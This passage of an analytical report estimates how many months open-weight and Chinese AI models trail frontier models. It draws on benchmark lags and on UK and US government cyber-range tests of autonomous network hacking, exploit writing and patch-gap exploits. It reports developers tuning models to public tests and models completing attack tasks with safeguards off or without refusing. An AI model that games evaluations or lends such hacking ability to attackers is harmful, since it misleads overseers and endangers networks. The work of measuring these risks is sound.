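Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a more extreme case. Raschka puts it 71 days behind, but Epoch AI rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the time, because Epoch AI counts a difference that isn't statistically significant as a tie. Llama's result also helps explain why Epoch AI found a shorter average lag for open models than for Chinese ones. Llama is open but American, so it lowers only the open-model average. The Chinese comparison also used a stricter rule, which counts two models as equal only if they score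 within one point of each other.

Another approach is to fit a trend line to each group's best scores and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. The result then depends less on when individual models were released. Cloutier and colleagues find that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a new model every 51 days on average, so matching to the next model up or down can change a lag by weeks. But a trend line also hides a genuine break from the trend. Kimi K3 was above the Chinese trend, so its trend-line lag was longer than its nearest-match lag on both indexes that scaling01 used. Its successor was only 64 days behind on the Progress Index at release, which suggests that Kimi K3 was more than a lucky outlier, at least by that measure.

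### Which tests go into the index

Measured by the same method in the same week, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. On the Intelligence Index, it ranked between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which were 49 and 37 days old when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. On the ECI, it ranked between two OpenAI models from February and March. Raschka puts it 95 days behind on the Progress Index when its weights came out.

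At the time, tests of AI agents and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index, by scaling01's count. Kimi K3 was very good at this kind of work, but on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The post therefore treats the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability. The ECI estimate is uncertain too, since it came from the first few results available and had a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2.

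A developer's own choice of tests can hide the lag. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, in which it beat Opus 4.8 on 30 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Of these tests, 24 covered vision or agent work, none covered hacking, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and there was little hard mathematics. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline largely on Arena, a site that ranks models by comparing their outputs. On Arena, Kimi K3 had beaten both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, so it had really caught up, but in a narrow skill.

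### Public tests and private ones

The LessWrong analysis found nearly twice the lag on private benchmarks as on public ones. The most likely explanation is that developers tune their models to public tests. A developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test, or fail to remove the test's questions from the training data, and either will raise the score by more than the underlying ability. Followers seem to do this more than leaders, which Epoch AI gives as a reason its own four-month figure may be too short.

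CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the effect in a single model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but on CAISI's tests it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them to make the Chinese model look bad. The table gives some of CAISI's results.

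| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2: abstract puzzles (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA Diamond: PhD-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience: olympiad and research-level science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
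| OTIS-AIME-2025: competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |

V4 Pro matched or nearly matched Opus 4.6 on science and mathematics but was 14 to 17 points behind on the first three tests. Tuning cannot fully explain this pattern. The hacking test uses challenges from a university training platform, so it isn't private in the way PortBench is. All three models score above 90% on the mathematics test, which leaves little room for a difference. The private tests in this set are also harder than the others.

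The LessWrong analysis has the same problem because all three of its reasoning benchmarks are private. People who run private tests also often use outside companies to host Chinese models, to keep the questions from the developers, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro on cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings and first checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's GPQA result. V4 Pro still did much worse on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 than on the public tests, so poor hosting can't explain its eight-month lag.

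Some private tests may instead favour the leaders. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, and companies that test closed models on ARC-AGI must send the questions to the developers' servers. Either could raise leaders' scores and make followers look further behind than they are.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that 60% of it used private questions or answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. The company also replaced easy tests with harder ones, which spreads scores out, so the private questions and answers account for only part of the change.

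Private benchmark results deserve more weight in judging the catch-up claim, because an attacker needs a model that can break into a network it has never seen, which is more like an unseen test than a familiar one. Eight to ten months is therefore a more cautious planning figure than three or four. The gap in real work could be even larger, because developers train on the kinds of tasks that appear in benchmarks even when the exact questions are secret.

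### Uneven skills

A single capability score describes followers poorly because it rests on the assumption that a model better at one thing is better at everything. Followers tend to be strongest where results are easy to check and tests are well known, so their overall lag depends on how much weight each skill gets. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields. Among the nine benchmarks for which it published V4 Pro's scores, hacking and abstract reasoning have one test each, while mathematics has three. Half the total weight therefore falls on the three tests where V4 Pro was furthest behind. If every test counted equally, those three would carry a third of the weight, and V4 Pro would look closer to the frontier.

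CAISI's choice is defensible, because three mathematics tests measure much the same ability. But the eight-month figure is an average that doesn't apply to any particular skill, so an institution worried about one capability needs the lag for that capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag for hacking a little below CAISI's overall figure.

A large jump within one skill can also make the measured lag longer. In the LessWrong analysis, Kimi K2.5 was the first open model to pass an ARC-AGI-2 score that leaders had reached about ten months earlier. The model was less far behind overall, and in the same jump it passed higher scores that leaders had reached more recently. Counting every score that a release passes gives a longer average lag than Raschka's method, which counts only the highest.

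All the estimates compare models that the public can use, so they leave out whatever leaders and followers have kept to themselves.

### Whether the lag has changed since 2023

Cloutier and colleagues make the most explicit case that the gap is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras and give each its own set of tests, because a benchmark is of little use once every good model passes it. They then measure how long open models took to overtake each era's first closed model. That time roughly halved with each era. Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, nearly 17 months after OpenAI began selling it to developers. An updated DeepSeek R1 passed o1-preview in 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5, the first reliable agent, in 4.8 months.

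This argument addresses a weakness of long-running indexes, which may give weight to old skills that nobody now pays for. But it rests on only three intervals, which depend on the choice of starting model. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the tests for the latest era, and open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which is more than half of the 8.5-month interval. In the first era, GPT-4 had overtaken GPT-3.5 Turbo by March 2023, so the 17-month interval measures the lag behind a model that soon stopped being the frontier. The tests are also mostly public. Cloutier and colleagues concede that Kimi K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their tests, yet they prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

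Dborin found a similar decline in the lag on the Intelligence Index from the summer of 2024 onwards, so steady that a straight line reached zero on 3 December 2026, the day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. But the average lag over the 18 separate sets of scores was almost flat for the whole period, so the lag on the headline index can fall while the lag on most skills stays constant.

The evidence that the lag has grown comes mainly from the LessWrong analysis, in which the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has since lengthened on both public and private tests. The two groups of tests share no benchmarks, so a quirk of one benchmark is unlikely to explain why they agree. However, two other factors could have affected both results: an AI model made the first judgments about which data points to keep, and many of the older scores came from the developers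 themselves.

Epoch AI's increase from three months to four points the same way but is weak evidence, because four lies well inside the earlier estimate's interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI also warned in October 2025 that the latest gap probably looked larger than it was, since several new open models didn't yet have scores. Raschka's lags at release show no clear direction:

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
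|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

On balance, open models have stayed roughly three to six months behind closed models on public tests since mid-2024, with large swings around individual releases. Before that, Chinese labs had narrowed their lag considerably. They took 14 months to match GPT-4, and on the LessWrong benchmarks their lag was clearly longer than open models' in general until Llama 3.1 came out, but about the same afterwards. It is hard to say whether the lag has shortened again since the summer of 2026. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro are good evidence that it has, but most estimates from private tests predate them.

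Followers that stay the same number of months behind have still fallen further behind in ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, so a five-month lag now equals almost twice as many points as it would have at the old pace.

Benchmark lags support the catch-up claim, since the lag on private tests would have to more than double to reach two years. Followers may still take longer to match Mythos Preview than the backward-looking figures suggest. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI and extended the Chinese trend line to that level. The line reached it in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a 90% band of 8.7 to 14.4 months. The same trend lines gave a backward-looking lag of only 6.1 months, probably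 because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump than expected from the American trend.

These figures don't measure a typical well-funded lab, because the lag between groups at each date uses only the best follower. That follower was Meta in July 2024, DeepSeek in January 2025 and Moonshot in late 2026. Each change of best follower shortens the measured lag, even if the lab that lost its place never catches up again. Amazon has far more money than Moonshot, but on 3 December its model was almost twice as many days behind.

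## Government tests of how fast hacking ability spread

Hacking is the only disruptive capability whose spread the same public bodies have tested repeatedly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, and its American counterpart, CAISI, tests Chinese models against American ones. On AISI's tests, the best open-weight models released since the start of 2025 have been four to ten months behind the leading models. In December 2026, AISI found that one of these open-weight models had matched a Mythos model from June.

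### Short tasks and simulated networks

AISI's narrow tasks each test one skill, such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The model has to break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of these tasks for comparisons over time. Of these, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit those with one to three years in the field, 19 those with three to ten years, and 8 those with more than ten. Each model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

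AISI also measures a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a task's length is the estimated time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. In November 2025, it estimated that the leading models' time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months.

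The other instrument is the cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack over many steps without help. The range AISI has used most is "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a corporate network that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete. The network has about 20 machines, and the model starts with access to it. A model usually gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. AISI records how many steps the model completes as well as whether it finishes, which helps when few models finish.

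### Two leaders in April

Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at them. An early version of the model completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A later version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in three of ten.

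OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month and finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. According to Epoch AI, sceptics of Anthropic's warnings pointed out that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. On The Last Ones, it equalled only the early version of Mythos Preview, but ten attempts are too few to tell which model was better. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur more than a third of the time. OpenAI was already a leader, so GPT-5.5 shows that the leading labs were close together, not that a lab that had been behind had caught up.

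The narrow tasks are also now too easy to measure how far ahead the April models are. Only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt.

### Four to seven months behind in July

When AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models in July 2026, the best open model for hacking was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. On the narrow tasks, it did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On the ranges, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The published lag of four to seven months comes from these two results. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

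An attack on a real organisation is more like a range than a narrow task, which would favour the longer figure. But AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11 and then stopped, perhaps because it lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain such a long plan.

AISI tested one other candidate for best open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking even at release. The lag of four to seven months therefore applies to the best open model, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind on one of the two tests.

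The lag shrank in months, but the gap in ability may not have narrowed. If the leaders' time horizon doubles every eight months, they can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as a follower six to ten months behind can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, they can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as a follower four to seven months behind can. This comparison is rough because AISI fitted the two doubling times to overlapping periods, but it does not show that followers had closed the gap in ability.

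AISI did not tune its setup for the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Comparing models at equal token limits also doesn't account for differences in price. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro. For the price of one range run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro. But the extra runs are useful only if the model sometimes succeeds, and on a real network the failed runs might alert someone.

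### Kimi K3's low scores

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and on one general index it was less than two months behind the leading models. A week later the British and American institutes published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which placed it well below those models in hacking.

The assessment used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and earns credit for each stage it reaches toward a complete exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The difference was clearest at the last stage, where the attacker can run any code on the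 target. The top American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts. The table combines this result with AISI's earlier ones.

| Model | Released | Attempts that finished | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
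| Mythos Preview, later version | April 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable US models tested by July | – | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

UK AISI and CAISI used "significantly below" the leaders to describe Kimi K3's score, not how many months it was behind. Its average falls between those of Opus 4.6 and the early Mythos Preview, so on this range it was about three to five months behind, no worse than GLM-5.2's lag in the same month's study. The leaders had made one of their largest jumps in the spring, so a model only a few months behind could score significantly below them. ExploitBench lacks scores for older closed models, so the same calculation isn't possible there, and Kimi K3's lag in exploit writing may well have been longer.

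General benchmarks hid the difference partly because good models now get similar scores on many of them. An earlier CAISI evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a predecessor of Kimi K3, shows how much this can conceal:

| Model | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | Cybench (hacking) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.8% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 90.2% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 89.3% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.5% | 16.7% |

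The four models scored within three points of one another on general knowledge, but their hacking scores differed by as much as 57 points. The general index on which Kimi K3 did best also gave more than half its weight to agent work and coding, the model's strongest areas.

The Decoder suggested distillation as another cause. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a model trained on text copied from Claude would learn little about writing exploits. The two institutes tested the American models with such safeguards switched off, which exposed abilities that outsiders could hardly have copied. This explanation is plausible, but the assessment doesn't test it. Opus 4's scores also show that a model can lead in general knowledge and trail badly in hacking without being a copy of another model.

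UK AISI and CAISI called their assessment preliminary. They could run only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of difficulties hosting it, and they based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, whereas other models' scores include many kinds of task.

### From GLM-5.3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

By October Z.ai had a stronger model, GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave it 160 on a version of its capability index that covers only hacking. GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157, while GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April, scored 162 and 165. Barry's figure of a six-to-seven-month lag is based on this comparison. The leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had already reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, so differences of two or three points mean little.

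Epoch AI also tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser, whose security fixes become public before users receive them. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could produce working exploits in that interval for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A model can therefore endanger users who are waiting for an update even if it is less capable than the leading models.

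Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro later in October and published its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given to vetted users in June. Because leading models now finished The Last Ones quite often, AISI used three new ranges with stronger security.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test ranges. The first, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows basic security guidance and has antivirus software on every machine. In the advanced version, the model starts outside the network with no password, and the machines run up-to-date software. The third range, Zero Energy, has no planted route for an attacker, and a security review found no known way in.

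| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (23 steps) | finished 3 of 10, average step 20 | finished 2 of 10, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | finished 1 of 10 | finished 0 of 10, best attempt reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | finished 0 of 12 | finished 0 of 12 |

Three successes against two is weak evidence that the models are equally capable. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would beat one that succeeds 40% of the time in about one such comparison in ten. The average steps and the similar results on the advanced range strengthen the case for equality. Zero Energy adds little, because two models that both score zero could still differ substantially in ability.

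Each successful Kimi run cost about $42, not counting failed attempts. If failed attempts cost the same, the total cost was about $140 per success on Doing Life and about $420 for the one success on the advanced range. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, notes that AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held since July. The length of the lag depends on which Anthropic model is counted as the first to reach that level. According to Epoch AI, Mythos 5 was only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in hacking benchmarks. If Mythos Preview would have done as well on the new ranges, the lag is six and a half months, counted from April. Both figures are longer than the lag on the general index that Raschka used,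 where Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leaders by about two months at release.

The table shows when other labs came close to Mythos Preview, counting from its announcement on 7 April 2026.

| Model | Time after 7 April | How close it came |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | less than a month | Equalled the early version on The Last Ones; 162 against 165 on Epoch AI's hacking index |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | about six months, by the date of Epoch AI's comparison | 160 against 165 on the same index |
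| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | six and a half months | Matched the later Mythos 5 on new ranges |

For attacks on simulated networks, one follower caught up in just over a quarter of the two years allowed. The evidence does not show a complete match with Mythos Preview, because the institutes have published no result for Kimi K3.1 Pro on The Last Ones, and the December tests left out exploit writing, Anthropic's main reason for withholding Mythos Preview.

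A week earlier, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) had reported on three OpenAI models that attacked Zero Energy with their safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, though Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error had given the model a head start. Even allowing for that, the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is much clearer than any between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5. Moonshot had caught up with Anthropic's June model but was still far behind OpenAI.

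*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. It is still unclear how much danger these models pose to a well-run network. None of the ranges had human defenders, and the tests did not penalise models for setting off alarms. Doing Life was more realistic than The Last Ones because it had antivirus software, but it still had a planted attack route and lacked cloud services. Leading models and those behind them faced the same simplified networks, so the measured lag between them could be about right even if the success rates are far too high. However, none of the tests rewarded staying hidden, so if the leading models are better at it, the measured lag is too short.

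### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot could have released a stronger hacking model than Kimi K3.1 Pro. As the company increased post-training, it noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. It traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed both before releasing the weights but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

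*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports how removing some of the training data affected results on Moonshot's internal test, in which the model must write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. A version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. The removal doubled the failure rate, but the model still solved most tasks, evidently because much of its ability came from general coding skill, which no lab wants to remove.

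The catch-up claim is about what a follower can build, so the relevant model is the stronger version, which AISI never tested. The measured lag also depends on what Moonshot chooses to release. Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to advance the state of the art in hacking, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Another lab might release everything it has. Outsiders can't check the 81% or the comparison with closed models, because the test is private. They also can't compare the 81% with Kimi K3's 32.2% on ExploitBench, because the two tests use different software and scoring.

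The filtered model still did not refuse any of AISI's attack tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it or trick it into helping.

### Biology and AI research

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results. That seems right, because hacking has features that help trailing labs catch up. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so a lab can run reinforcement learning on huge numbers of attempts without human graders. Hacking ability also improves with coding ability, which every lab is trying to sell.

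Skill in dangerous biology may spread more slowly than skill in hacking. Testing whether a model's advice would help someone produce a dangerous pathogen requires slow laboratory work, which a training program can't check automatically. If leaders filter dangerous biology questions as Anthropic filters hacking, distillation won't transfer much of the skill. A lab could also probably remove specialised biology from its training data with less damage to its products than if it removed coding. But much biological knowledge is in published papers that any lab can train on. The British and American comparisons of leaders and followers described here don't include dangerous biology, so they can't show which of these considerations matters more.

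One small test suggests that followers may be further behind in AI research than in breaking into networks. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as analysing data, designing studies and writing short reports, with one attempt at each. Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra performed best, but that no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The leading closed models did best on well-defined work such as coding, while open-weight models struggled even with that. Eleven tasks from one employer are too small a sample to estimate the lag in months, and most of them were not research on building better models.

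Automated AI research also costs far more to run than automated hacking. A trailing lab that matched the leader's automated researcher would still need enough chips to run many copies of it and their proposed experiments, whereas a successful attack on AISI's simulated company took about $42 of computing.

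## The record of well-funded labs that tried to reach the frontier

Most of the measured lags are for whichever follower was closest to the frontier at the time, so they leave out the labs that spent heavily and fell short. The table below includes both groups and covers eleven attempts by ten labs, with Meta counted twice because it rebuilt its AI effort in 2025. An attempt counts as near the frontier if it led to a public model no more than about six months behind on at least one outside measure.

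Some of the times are upper limits, because an earlier model might also have qualified. The last column gives scores from the Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis rebuilt in October 2026, on which Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The lags in days come from Raschka.

| Lab | Start or restart | Money and compute | Model near the frontier | Months taken | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | Data centres worth an estimated $48.7 billion | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 | Grok 4.8 in testing, Grok 5 overdue |
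| DeepSeek | July 2023 | Funded by a hedge fund; about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 | R1, January 2025 | 18 | V4.1 Flash scored 32 |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | Over $1 billion by 2024; 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 37 or less | Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46; 64 days behind when its weights came out |
| Z.ai | 2019 | With MiniMax, under a tenth of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending | GLM-5.2, June 2026 (hacking) | about 84 or less | GLM-5.3 scored 32 |
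| Meta, first attempt | February 2023 (first Llama model) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 17 | Superseded |
| Meta, second attempt | Mid-2025 | A gigawatt data centre; $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI | Muse Spark 1.3, September 2026 | 14 or less | Muse Wonder scored 44 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | About €2.8 billion by September 2025 | None clearly | – | Open models scored 32 or less in October |
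| Amazon | 2023 | Capital spending over $125 billion in 2025, mostly for its cloud business | Ergo, December 2026 | about 40 | 175 days behind at release |
| Inflection | 2022 | About $1.5 billion | None | – | Gave up the race in March 2024 |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | $3 billion by April 2025 | None known | – | Outside October's top six |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | $2 billion in its first round | None known | Two years end in February 2027 | Outside October's top six |

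The starting dates are not strictly comparable. Z.ai was building language models years before ChatGPT made them a business, and Meta had run a large AI research lab since 2013, so it did not start from nothing in 2023.

### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and bet on building a very large cluster of chips faster than anyone else. In 2024 the company turned a disused factory in Memphis into Colossus, a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips. It says the work took 122 days. It trained Grok 3 there and released it in February 2025. Five months later, Grok 4 briefly topped the Intelligence Index, which no other newcomer in the table has done.

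The lead lasted about a month, until OpenAI released GPT-5. Musk responded by planning a bigger model, Grok 5. According to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* ("How strong can Grok 5 really be?", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Musk told investors in November 2025 that it would have six trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, and gave it a 10% chance of being artificial general intelligence. The company planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. In April Musk said that seven models were in training at once, including one with ten trillion parameters, but the company had still not released Grok 5 by 7 December.

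xAI (now part of Musk's rocket company and called SpaceXAI) stayed close to the frontier with smaller models. In July it released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). On 12 August, 34 days after the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, iClarified reported that Grok 4.6 matched it on an AI index (*SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6, Matching GPT-5.6 Sol on AI Index*, 2026). That put xAI about five weeks behind OpenAI on that index. But on 10 November, when someone asked Musk whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5, he said no. He called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece and thought Grok 5 would surpass it, perhaps in another two or three months.

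A shortage of chips can't explain this. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026), citing Epoch AI, puts the Memphis campus at 670,000 AI chips and 1.29 gigawatts in September. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated in late November, estimates that the newer site alone has the computing power of 1,475,000 Nvidia H100s. Running at 40% of its theoretical peak, that site could repeat the entire training of Kimi K2.5 in under three hours.

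Part of the trouble was getting the chips to work together. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX could not get Colossus 1 to work well for Grok. Connecting it to two other campuses more than ten miles away caused delays in moving data, its network was ageing, and it mixed several generations of chips, while the newer buildings use only one. SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

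Software was another problem. Musk said in December that the team had spent six to eight months rewriting its programs for training, reinforcement learning and running models, with help from engineers who had worked on Starlink satellites and the Starship rocket. Grok 5 may benefit if the rewrite works. But those months count against the two years a follower has to catch up, and a lab with better software would not have needed them, even if it had fewer chips.

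### Moonshot

Moonshot started in Beijing in the same month as xAI. Alibaba led a funding round of over $1 billion in early 2024, which is less than SpaceX now collects from Anthropic each month for one old data centre. In January 2025, on the day DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5 and reported that it matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests. Because those figures were the company's own, the table uses a later model, Kimi K2.6, which outside analysts found had passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months.

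Moonshot's compute is small compared with a leader's, but it seems to be growing fast. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used 32 billion of its parameters for each token. According to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a Chinese news report on the release of the weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the successor family, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the model on which it built K3.1 Pro, on as much text as K2.5, the run took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would be more than three times K2.5's total six months later, though still slightly less than GPT-4 took in 2023.

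The company got from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro in three months by keeping the base model, running large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, and replacing some of the attention layers, which relate each token to the rest of the text, with a kind that needs less compute. Agent Arena uses real users' sessions to estimate how much better or worse a model does than average. K3.1 Pro scored +5.1% and K3 scored +0.9%, based on over 17,500 sessions. Most of the gain came from fewer failed computer commands and fewer complaints.

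Moonshot has also focused on skills that help it get more out of scarce chips. scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that control how a chip calculates. Faster kernels let a lab run more experiments on the same hardware.

This brought Moonshot close to the leaders on some measures but not on others. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index as it stood on 23 October. Only Opus 5.5 scored higher. Four days later it ranked seventh at best on the rebuilt index, and it was thirteenth on Agent Arena. It had the highest score of any model, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. But it scored 34% on a similar test that uses scientific research tasks, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and 37% on a set of very hard exam questions, against 68% for Opus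 5.5.

Moonshot most likely caught up in the areas where it concentrated its effort, as one would expect of a lab without the resources to work on everything. This matters because the catch-up claim concerns one capability at a time. Moonshot's growth in broad capability looks less impressive. In July, scaling01's trend lines had it gaining 13.8 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as OpenAI's 14.3 but far below Anthropic's 25. Even so, Moonshot's trend line reached the estimated level of Mythos Preview in late December 2026, less than nine months after Anthropic announced that model.

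### Meta

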